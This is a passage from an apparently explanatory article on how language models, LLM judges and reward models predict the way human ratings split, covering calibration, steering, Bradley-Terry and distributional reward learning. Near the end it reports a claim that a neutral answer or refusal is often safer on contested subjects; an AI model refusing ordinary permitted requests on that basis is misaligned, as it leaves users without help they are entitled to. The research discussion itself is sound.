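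Reinforcement learning can narrow the distribution further, because it makes a model more likely to give answers that receive high rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 when the model's answer matches that of a randomly chosen rater and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then the linear score, so on the 62/25/13 item the average is highest when the model always answers "entailment". Training can therefore teach the model to stop expressing people's disagreement even when the reward reflects that disagreement perfectly.

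Developers usually soften this effect with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. If *p*⁰ is the original distribution, *rᵢ* the reward for answer *i* and *β* the weight of the penalty, the best distribution is

*pᵢ* ∝ *p*⁰*ᵢ* exp(*rᵢ*/*β*).

Suppose the original model gives entailment, the majority label, a probability of 0.62 and the other two labels 0.25 and 0.13. If entailment earns a reward of 1, the other labels earn 0, and the penalty weight *β* is 0.5, the probability of entailment is multiplied by e², about 7.4. After rescaling, the three probabilities are 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03. A smaller *β* would concentrate the probability even more.

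None of this has to affect the percentages a model states. If the question is what percentage of people would choose entailment, there is a single correct answer, such as "62%", and a model can give that answer a probability close to 1. This would explain why GPT-4 could state survey results fairly well while its token probabilities were worse than a uniform guess.

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) did this with Gemma and Qwen models, and the instruction-tuned version had worse calibration in all ten comparisons. The paper proposes further training on many datasets in which the answers vary, so that the model covers the range of plausible answers and adapts to examples in the prompt. Opt-ICL's developers did much the same before training on the competition data.

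On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the resulting models had a lower loss than the pretrained versions in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. They had the best calibration of the three versions in nine of 15. Their accuracy matched that of the pretrained models in ten cases, improved in three and fell in two. On tasks with free-text answers, they matched the pretrained models in 28 of 33 cases, did better in four and worse in one. Post-training therefore does not have to narrow a model's answers, though here it mostly preserved what the pretrained model already had.

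### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning could improve these predictions by bringing out the different ways people might read an item, but it could also push the model towards a single answer. Ni and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method reinforces correct answers on tasks where a program can check them, such as mathematics and coding. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and smaller models trained on its output. Each had an instruction-tuned counterpart built on the same base model. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

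The items were posts that might contain hate speech, online comments that might express emotions, and pairs of chatbot replies from which raters had chosen the more helpful one. For each of five yes/no questions, Ni and colleagues took 1,000 random items and 200 contested ones, on which at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority. Averaging their results for the contested items over model sizes and questions gives these errors in the predicted share of "yes" votes.

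| Model and prompt | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary model, asked to reason first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Model trained to reason | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Asking an ordinary model to reason helped, especially without examples. Models trained to reason did worse than ordinary models that reasoned on request, and across 50 matched settings they beat their counterparts on contested items only 18% of the time. Without examples, however, models trained to reason had a lower average error than ordinary models that answered immediately.

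On the random items, most of which divided people less, the reasoning models had the smaller error in 62% of settings. A model that leans towards consensus would show this pattern, doing better on clear items and worse on contested ones. Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning on 40 items where DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart disagreed. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the rating guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's reasoning took account of raters' different backgrounds. Extending the reasoning models' output, by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with the word "Wait", rarely helped.

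All six averages in the table are poor in absolute terms. The contested items have minority shares between one third and one half, so a program that always predicted 50% would have an error of at most 0.167. This program could not identify contested items, and it has an advantage because 50% was chosen with the knowledge that all 200 items are contested. Still, the models failed, on average, to predict that these items were close to evenly split.

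Models trained on votes usually did better than any prompted model. DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier trained on votes, reached a correlation of 0.55 between predicted and actual variance on random hate speech items, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model. The exception was chatbot preferences, where DeBERTa's correlation was 0.02 and the best prompted model's was 0.23. Increasing the size of the language models improved their predictions of the majority label more reliably than their predictions of how votes split on contested items.

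Examples in the prompt usually improved predictions for hate speech, but they increased the error for chatbot preferences in every setting. Muscato and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that instructions to consider several perspectives helped the models predict the majority label but not the spread of individual judgements.

### Averaging several answers

A developer can also use more computation on each item by asking for several forecasts. For LeWiDi-2025, Ruiz and colleagues collected ten forecasts per item from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from April 2025. They either averaged the ten forecasts or had a second model choose the best one.

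To choose a forecast, Ruiz and colleagues had the second model grade each step of the reasoning behind each one as "great", "okay" or "bad", then took the forecast with the best average grade. This is a version of best-of-N sampling, which works well in mathematics. They compared both methods with a single forecast and with an "oracle" that picks whichever of the ten is closest to the actual votes. The table shows distances on the competition's training data, which they had not used for training. Their MP and VEN figures appear to be on half the scale of the competition leaderboard.

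| Method | CSC | Par | MP | VEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Average of ten | 0.91 | 1.78 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Best of ten, chosen by a model | 1.01 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Best of ten, chosen by the oracle | 0.51 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Averaging reduced the distance by 8 or 9% on every dataset. Some reduction was almost certain, because under the Manhattan and Wasserstein distances the average of several forecasts is never further from the votes than the forecasts are on average. If 60% of raters see irony and two forecasts say 80% and 40%, each is off by 20 points but their average is right. If the forecasts are 80% and 70%, their average is off by 15 points, the same as the mean of the two errors. Averaging therefore helps when forecasts err in different directions, and Ruiz and colleagues found the largest gains on items where the ten forecasts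 varied most. Mixing each forecast with a uniform distribution also made the forecasts less confident, but it did not help.

Choosing the best forecast gave almost no improvement, although the same method raised the rate of correct answers by 14% and 18% on two sets of mathematics problems. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 writes vaguer steps about disagreement than about mathematics, and that both models use far less computation on it, probably because their post-training concentrated on mathematics, code and science.

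Grading a model's reasoning steps also cannot reveal which prediction is closest to the votes when the same steps support several predictions. In one sarcasm item, a friend tells Steve bluntly that no girl is worth quitting his job for. The model reasoned sensibly that most people would find this direct and not sarcastic. It then considered probabilities of 70%, 80% and 90% for the lowest rating and chose 70%, though its reasoning supports all three.

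The oracle's large gains exaggerate what better selection could achieve. Most items have only about four or five votes, and the oracle chooses the forecast that happens to match them, including their sampling noise, which no method could do without access to the votes.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' replies, because human ratings are slow and expensive. The judge usually gives a single score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that this discards useful information even when a developer wants only one number, because the mean of the judge's distribution over scores predicted human preferences better than its most probable score. For example, if one reply gets a 4 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%, and another gets a 4 with 60% and a 3 with 40%, both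 have a most probable score of 4, but their means are 4.4 and 3.6.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the distributions of six small judges, using weights that vary by item. This raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.304 for equal weights to 0.383. But the method is meant to predict one score, and it would distort a forecast of how people split because it multiplies the judges' probabilities together and then sharpens the result. If all six judges gave two ratings probabilities of 80% and 20%, the combined forecast would be 88% and 12%.

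If a judge's distribution is meant to represent people, it should match the distribution of their ratings. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a reliable judge must model the full distribution of preferences in a stated population, which training on single labels does not teach. A developer with several human ratings per reply can pursue this by changing the judge's weights, adjusting its output, or altering its internal activations.

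*Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) fine-tunes the judge to minimise the KL divergence between the human ratings and its own distribution, and adds a cross-entropy term to stabilise training. If the target in that term is the vote shares, the term has the same gradient as KL and only changes the size of the training steps. If the target is the majority label, the combined loss favours overconfidence. For the 62/25/13 item, with weights of 0.8 on KL and 0.2 on the majority label, the prediction that minimises this loss would be 70/20/10. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, points out that this approach uses the observed ratings directly and needs no change to the model's architecture.

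Post-hoc calibration leaves the model unchanged and learns a correction to its output. Temperature scaling is the simplest version. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared it with two other corrections on 2,000 texts, using GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen models without fine-tuning. Subtracting each model's average bias for each emotion reduced the Jensen-Shannon measure by 9.5% for GPT and 11.3% for Llama, but could increase it for Qwen3-8B, whose errors were less one-sided. Isotonic regression helped most for every model and also improved entropy correlation. The best corrected model still performed much worse than a fine-tuned one.

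Steindl and colleagues (2026) developed NAPHA, a calibration method specifically for judges. Lyu and colleagues describe it as taking the entropy of the judge's output into account and fitting the correction to human soft labels. In their tests, NAPHA reduced the average Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.565 to 0.449, or to 0.396 in a version that used log probabilities. Dirichlet calibration, an older and more general method, reduced it to 0.377. Lyu and colleagues were testing a competing method of their own, so an independent comparison would be useful.

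### Human-Residual Steering

That competing method is Human-Residual Steering, published in October 2026. Calibration can use only the few probabilities the judge outputs, and these can be the same for two very different replies. The judge's internal activity contains much more information about each reply, so a correction to that activity can treat the two replies differently.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. The judge reads a prompt containing the reply and the rating criterion. At one chosen layer, the method takes the hidden state *h* at the end of the prompt and replaces it with

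*h*′ = *h* + *α V a*(*x*).

The columns of *V* are a small set of directions in which the hidden state can move, the same for every item. The coefficients *a*(*x*) set how far it moves in each direction for item *x*, and *α* scales the whole correction. The coefficients are a linear function of the hidden state and the judge's original scores for the possible ratings. The remaining layers then process *h*′ as usual and produce a new distribution over the ratings.

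Lyu and colleagues first checked whether such a correction could work in principle. For each item, they searched for the smallest change to the hidden state that would make the output match that item's human ratings. With the judge Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the average distance over 14 benchmarks from 0.565 to 0.179. When they restricted the changes to eight shared directions, the distance was 0.241. These results show that a few directions are enough to express most of the needed corrections. They don't indicate how accurate a predictor could be, because the search used the test ratings and so fitted their noise too.

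Training then adjusts only *V* and the formula for the coefficients. The judge's weights stay fixed, although gradients pass back through its later layers. For ordered ratings, the loss is the ranked probability score of the new distribution against each vote, averaged over the item's votes. For unordered ratings, it is the cross-entropy against slightly smoothed vote shares. A small penalty discourages large coefficients, and the developers choose *α* afterwards on validation data. Once trained, the system needs no human ratings for new items.

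The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance over the 14 benchmarks, which cover summaries, conversations, chatbot replies, code, language inference, sentiment and moral judgements.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Average distance |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling fitted to vote shares | 0.476 |
| NAPHA, log-probability version | 0.396 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
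| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on rating distributions | 0.338 |

Steering beat every calibrator on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Fine-tuning did better than steering on average in Lyu and colleagues' reimplementation of *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, but it trained 10.1 million parameters, about 88 times steering's 115,000. Steering also beat the best calibrator on most benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B as judges. All four judges tested are small models from 2024.

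Dirichlet calibration alone achieves 88% of the improvement from 0.565 to 0.352, so access to the hidden state adds fairly little. On ordered ratings, much of the extra improvement seems to come from the training loss. When Lyu and colleagues trained the steering with cross-entropy instead of the ranked probability score, its average over the 11 ordinal benchmarks worsened from 0.370 to 0.389. Dirichlet calibration averages 0.397 on the same benchmarks, so the steering's advantage over it shrinks from 0.027 to 0.008.

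It is doubtful that the ordinal loss improves the forecasts. Its gain over cross-entropy was only 0.002 when forecasts were scored on single votes with the ranked probability score, which is strictly proper. The Jensen-Shannon distance is less trustworthy here, because taking the square root makes the divergence's bias against small minorities much worse. If 20% of people would say "yes" and three people vote, a model that predicts 0% has an expected distance of 0.20, which is better than the 0.22 for a model that predicts the true share. The ranked probability score penalizes forecasts that neglect a minority less than cross-entropy does, so training on it may produce more concentrated forecasts, which score better on this distance.

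Other results don't depend on that distance. The mean of the corrected distribution had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the mean human rating, compared with 0.45 for the uncorrected judge and 0.47 for the best alternative tested on all the ordinal benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues also combined the corrected judge's predictions with human ratings for 10% of the items to estimate a population's average rating. On two datasets, the estimates were as precise as they would have been with 38 to 39% more human data. Using the uncorrected judge's predictions improved the estimates little or made them worse.

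The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial judges. It needs human ratings for each new criterion, because corrections learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others in preliminary tests. It also made some initially accurate predictions worse. For a commercial model, a developer with some human votes can ask for percentages, average several answers and use the votes to calibrate the result.

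## Reward models that predict how preferences split

Developers use a reward model to grade a chatbot's answers during training. The model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers usually train the reward model on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In this setting, the item is a pair of answers, and the human judgement distribution is the share of people who would prefer each answer.

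### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard link between rewards and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *r_A* and *r_B* are the rewards for two answers, the predicted share of people who prefer A is

P(A over B) = exp(*r_A*) / (exp(*r_A*) + exp(*r_B*)).

This is a softmax over two scores, so it depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, and 2.94 gives 95%.

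The training loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives to the answer the rater chose. This is the log score, which is strictly proper, so the average loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the observed share, as in soft-label training. An ordinary reward model trained on every vote should therefore learn, for example, that 70% of people prefer one answer to another.

Developers often combine the votes on each pair of responses into a majority label before training, which discards the split. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows, whether the vote was 4 to 0 or 3 to 1. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that models trained on vote shares gave smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels.

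Many pairs have no observed split because only one person judged them. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs with at least two votes in a well-known dataset of Reddit summaries and could keep only 3,217. With one vote per pair, the model has to infer from similar pairs what share of people prefer each option, and nobody can check that prediction for any particular pair.

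A single reward per answer also limits which shares the model can predict. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the two reward gaps add up, and the model must predict that 84% prefer A to C. If each person has a fixed ranking of the three answers, the actual share could be anything from 40% to 100%.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out an assumption under which the formula is exact for a single rater. The rater has a hidden value for each answer, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to both values, and picks the answer with the higher total. Pooled votes also follow the formula if all raters have the same hidden values. When their values differ, each pooled share is an average of the raters' different probabilities of choosing an answer, and usually no single set of rewards reproduces all the shares. *PEBS* (2026) makes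 a similar point about raters who use a scoring scale differently: pooling their data fits an average rater who may match none of them.

### Three groups in a circle

Suppose a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B.

| Comparison | Who agrees | True share | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | First and third groups | 2/3 | 1/2 |
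| B over C | First and second groups | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C over A | Second and third groups | 2/3 | 1/2 |

To predict the majority correctly in all three comparisons, the model would have to give A a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A, which is impossible. The best it can do is give all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives a condition that explains why. When every pair is equally common, the loss is lowest where each answer's predicted shares add up to the same total as its true shares. Answer A wins 2/3 of the votes against B and 1/3 against C, a total of 1. Equal rewards predict 1/2 against each, which also adds up to 1, and the same holds for B and C. The loss has only one minimum, apart from adding a constant to all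 rewards, so equal rewards must be that minimum.

The average log score of this fit is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the true shares, and collecting more votes will not eliminate the difference. A model that takes both answers as input together and outputs a share directly does not have this limit.

### How ordinary training adds up different people

The fit can go wrong even when preferences don't form a cycle. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the other 10%, all of whom value A at 0. Everyone values C at 2. The last column shows the best fit when all three pairs are equally common.

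| Comparison | True share | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

A has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and 60% of people prefer it to B. Yet the model gives B the highest reward and predicts that most people prefer B to A. If C had not been in the data, the model would have predicted the 60% correctly.

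Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this follows a general rule. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is not part of the model's input, such as who the rater was. With hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the share of voters who prefer it to each other candidate, averaged over those candidates. Here A averages 60%, B 65% and C 25%. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally common pairs and a model that can give any answer any reward. Under Borda voting, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

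Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The few who need the grant lose far more from this than the others gain. No method can work out from comparisons alone how much people value an answer on average. Suppose one answer is 3 points better than the alternative for half of people and 1 point worse for the other half. It gets the same votes as an answer that is 1 point better for half and 3 points worse for the rest, although only the first is better than the alternative on average.

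### Distributional preference learning

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the mean-and-variance version, the scores for an answer form a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and

P(A over B) = Φ((*μ_A* − *μ_B*) / √(*σ_A*² + *σ_B*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores and calculates how often a random score for A would beat one for B, counting ties as half. Both versions train on the log score of ordinary comparisons.

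A wide range of scores suggests that a hidden difference affects how people judge the answer. But the mean-and-variance version cannot reproduce the circle of three groups either, because it predicts a majority for A only when A has the higher mean. The categorical version can represent mild cycles, just as some sets of dice with unusual numbers on their faces beat one another in a circle.

The main experiment used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The type of prompt usually showed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the other standard. They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each pair had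 one safe reply and one unsafe reply.

| Reward model and training data | Preferred the unsafe reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, ranked by a low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
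| The same, ranked by a low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking replies by the first percentile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both new models ranked the unsafe reply higher more often than the ordinary model did when they used the mean. An unsafe reply scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its predicted scores are widely spread and their first percentile is low.

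The models' scores also reflected the mixture of standards in the combined data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than the spread within each answer. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the figures are useful for comparing datasets but not as absolute measures of disagreement.

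This is good evidence that the method can find a strong conflict researchers planted in the data. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the conflict was between two sets of instructions and GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels. The experiment also did not compare predicted shares with several raters' votes.

### Telling divided pairs from clear ones

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on real votes from two datasets. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

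Most of the disagreement seems to be a matter of taste or interpretation. In samples that the researchers read, length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the divided MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. By contrast, *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), on reward models for generated video, treats items with high disagreement as noise unsuitable for training. Removing them would discard some bad votes but also leave the model with no examples of a real split.

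Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers from pairs on which they agreed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary reward models, they treated a smaller gap between the two answers' rewards as a sign of division.

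| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

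The ordinary models' AUROC was slightly worse than chance, even when they trained on every vote. Training on every vote mostly lowered the model's confidence on all pairs. On MultiPref, the average share it predicted for the higher-scoring answer fell from 79% to 67% on clear pairs and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters called ties. The AUROC was likely poor because a small gap between two answers' scores can also mean that they are about equally good, while answers that provoke strong opposite preferences tend to be very different.

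The new methods of Zhang and colleagues did better, but still not well. Part of the gain may come from richer labels, since these methods also learned from ties and from how strongly raters preferred an answer, or from separate scores for each answer. No model could score 1 on this test, because even when 10% of people would dissent on a pair, four raters will all agree about two thirds of the time. AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks the pairs, not whether a predicted 70% is really 70%.

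### Vote shares and ranges of scores

Fang and colleagues used proper scores to compare these approaches. They trained models built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using datasets with several votes per pair, and tested them on two other benchmarks. RewardBench marks one answer in each pair as better, while PPE-P records individual people's choices. The table gives Brier scores that count the squared error for only one of the two answers, so always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

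| Training method | MultiPref, tested on RewardBench | MultiPref, tested on PPE-P | HelpSteer3, tested on RewardBench | HelpSteer3, tested on PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.194 | 0.295 | 0.178 | 0.285 |
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 0.209 | 0.236 | 0.169 | 0.267 |
| Mean and variance | 0.201 | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.264 |
| Mean and variance with anchors | 0.167 | 0.239 | 0.141 | 0.246 |

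Training on vote shares worked better than training on majority labels on PPE-P with both training sets. On RewardBench it did worse with MultiPref, which is unsurprising because a benchmark with one right answer per pair rewards confidence. On PPE-P, only the anchored method did better than always predicting 50% with both training sets. Training on majority labels did worse than that baseline with both, and the other two methods did worse than it after training on HelpSteer3.

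Adding a variance made little difference by itself. Fang and colleagues attribute this to missing information, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted shares unchanged. A developer could still compare the spreads of two answers if that were the only problem. But most answers appear in very few comparisons, and a 70% share fits both a mean gap of 0.52 with a combined standard deviation of 1 and a mean gap of 1.05 with a combined standard deviation of 2.

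Their anchors are two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 16% chance of passing the second, its quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the chances were 69% and 31%, the standard deviation would be 2. The labels improved the scores, but they came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, so they don't show that the fitted spread matches disagreement between people.

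A bell curve also has only one peak, so it represents two opposing camps poorly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead generate scores by gradually refining random noise, as some image generators do, and the scores from repeated runs can form several peaks. They compared these scores with repeated human ratings and report more peaks where people disagreed more. However, the version trained on comparisons aims for the same score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in every pair, so its training targets don't include the share of people who preferred each answer.

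### Sets of reward functions

A model can easily predict the circle of three groups if it may use several reward functions. If each group gets its own function with a weight of one third, the functions that rank A above B have a total weight of exactly 2/3. Halpern and colleagues call a set of reward functions "pairwise calibrated" when, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that rank one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. They measure the error as the mean squared difference between that weight and that share.

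A small set of reward functions can come close to the true vote shares. If a developer could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on a pair with true share *p* would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*), or 0.01 with 25 people. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so Halpern and colleagues add functions one at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the remaining error, readjusting all the weights after each step.

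They tested sets of up to eight functions, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets, one of which used votes from other reward models. On held-out prompts, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible model that always predicts a 100% share for the majority's answer.

That rival is easy to beat. If the majority share on a pair is *p*, its squared error is (1 − *p*)², which exceeds the (*p* − ½)² of a constant 50% forecast by ¾ − *p*. On MultiPref, where *p* averages 63%, the constant forecast would beat the rival by 0.12. A more useful comparison would be a single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, which can predict any share for a single pair. The scores also include a noise floor because two of the datasets have about four raters per pair, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge.

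The functions in a set don't necessarily match real groups, because different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose half of people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If instead half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is half the population's favourite. Only votes on more than two answers at a time could distinguish these cases.

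### Choosing an answer when people are split

A chatbot trained with a correct reward model will not necessarily reproduce the split. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, so the gap in rewards is 0.85, and the chatbot initially gives both answers equally often. With the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained chatbot will choose A 70% of the time only if the penalty's weight is 1. With a weight of 0.1, it will choose A more than 99.9% of the time.

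Halpern and colleagues describe several alternatives. A system could show answers that suit different reward functions, or merge them into one. It could also use the function that best fits the user, or choose one at random in proportion to its weight. Matching the function to the user makes sense when deciding how long an answer about necklaces should be. Random choice would keep creative writing varied, but it would give some users who ask about safety a reply that most people consider harmful. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for highly contested subjects.

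Another possible policy is to rank answers by a low percentile, as in the jailbreak experiment. This avoids answers that some people strongly dislike, but it could penalise a harmless answer that divides people over style, and it would let a small minority block an answer that helps many others. In the Pell Grant example, the company could forecast perfectly that 80% of users would rather not see the information and still not know how much it is worth to the other 20%.

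## Scoring low-agreement items separately

Raters agree on most items in many datasets, so a model's average score can mainly reflect how it does on those items. In ConvAbuse, a set of conversations that raters checked for abuse of a chatbot, the raters were unanimous on 86% of items. A system that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would be right about 93% of the time. The best F1 score (a measure related to accuracy) on ConvAbuse in the 2023 LeWiDi competition was 94.4%, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023).

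This is the main reason to separately score low-agreement items, meaning those on which raters split by more than a stated threshold. But using the votes to choose these items can make a perfect model look bad, or give a good score to a model that uses no information about the items.

### Results by level of agreement

Nie and colleagues divided the pairs in ChaosNLI into bins of roughly equal size by the entropy of their 100 votes. They tested nine language models from 2018 to 2020, including BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on more than 900,000 pairs with single labels. Accuracy against the majority label fell from about 90% in the bin with the most agreement to about 50% in the bin with the least. Most of the models' shared errors were on pairs that divided people, so Nie and colleagues questioned whether it was worth trying to improve accuracy on those pairs.

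For example, the premise of one of their pairs describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Exactly 50 raters chose entailment and 50 chose neutral, so a model that gives either answer agrees with half the raters. But the Jensen-Shannon distance, which doesn't require a single right answer, also generally got worse as disagreement increased.

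The LeWiDi organisers did a similar analysis of the 14 best systems in the 2023 competition. They counted agreement as high if more than 83.3% of raters chose the same label, mid if 66.6 to 83.3% did, and low otherwise. F1 fell sharply with each drop in agreement. On items where each label had 40 to 60% of the votes, the systems' answers were wrong 46% of the time. F1 and cross-entropy were moderately correlated on high- and mid-agreement items but only weakly correlated on low-agreement items, so the choice of measure matters most where people disagree.

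Much of that 46% may come from the labels rather than the systems. Suppose that a share *q* of the population holds the minority view on a yes/no question, and that five raters split 3–2. The probability that the three are on the minority's side is

*q*³(1 − *q*)² / [*q*³(1 − *q*)² + *q*²(1 − *q*)³] = *q*.

If the true split is 60/40, a system that always gives the population's majority answer would not match the label on 40% of the items with a 3–2 vote. The organisers chose the hard label at random when the votes were tied, so every system would be wrong on about half of those items.

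Separate scores can also show where a training method helps. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected new votes on two sets of digit images. One was a sample of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other contained deliberately ambiguous, model-generated digits. An average of six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. Raters were unanimous on 60% of the MNIST images but only 19% of the ambiguous ones. The table gives the KL divergence for LeNet, a small image classifier.

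| Training labels | MNIST, unanimous | MNIST, divided | Ambiguous digits, unanimous | Ambiguous digits, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.178 | 2.214 | 0.529 | 1.612 |
| New majority labels | 0.175 | 1.661 | 0.266 | 0.905 |
| New soft labels | 0.181 | 0.669 | 0.262 | 0.479 |

Replacing the new majority labels with soft labels made almost no difference on unanimous images but more than halved the MNIST error on those that annotators disagreed on. An average over all images would have hidden this difference. If the network had simply become less confident on every image, its error on the unanimous ones would have risen.

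Collecting new votes both corrects wrong labels and provides soft labels, so the second row separates the two effects. The new votes changed the majority label on about 3% of the MNIST images and 33% of the ambiguous ones. On the unanimous ambiguous images, the new majority labels raised LeNet's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and soft labels added another 4.0. On the divided ambiguous images, the new majority labels and the soft labels each added 4.4 points.

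### Failures on clear items

Contested items can also hide failures on clear ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, tested language models as judges on several datasets with multiple human ratings. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the judge's most frequent answer over 20 samples agreed with the human majority. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, where each sentence pair had five human labels.

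| Human votes | Share of pairs | Agreement among people | Judge's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
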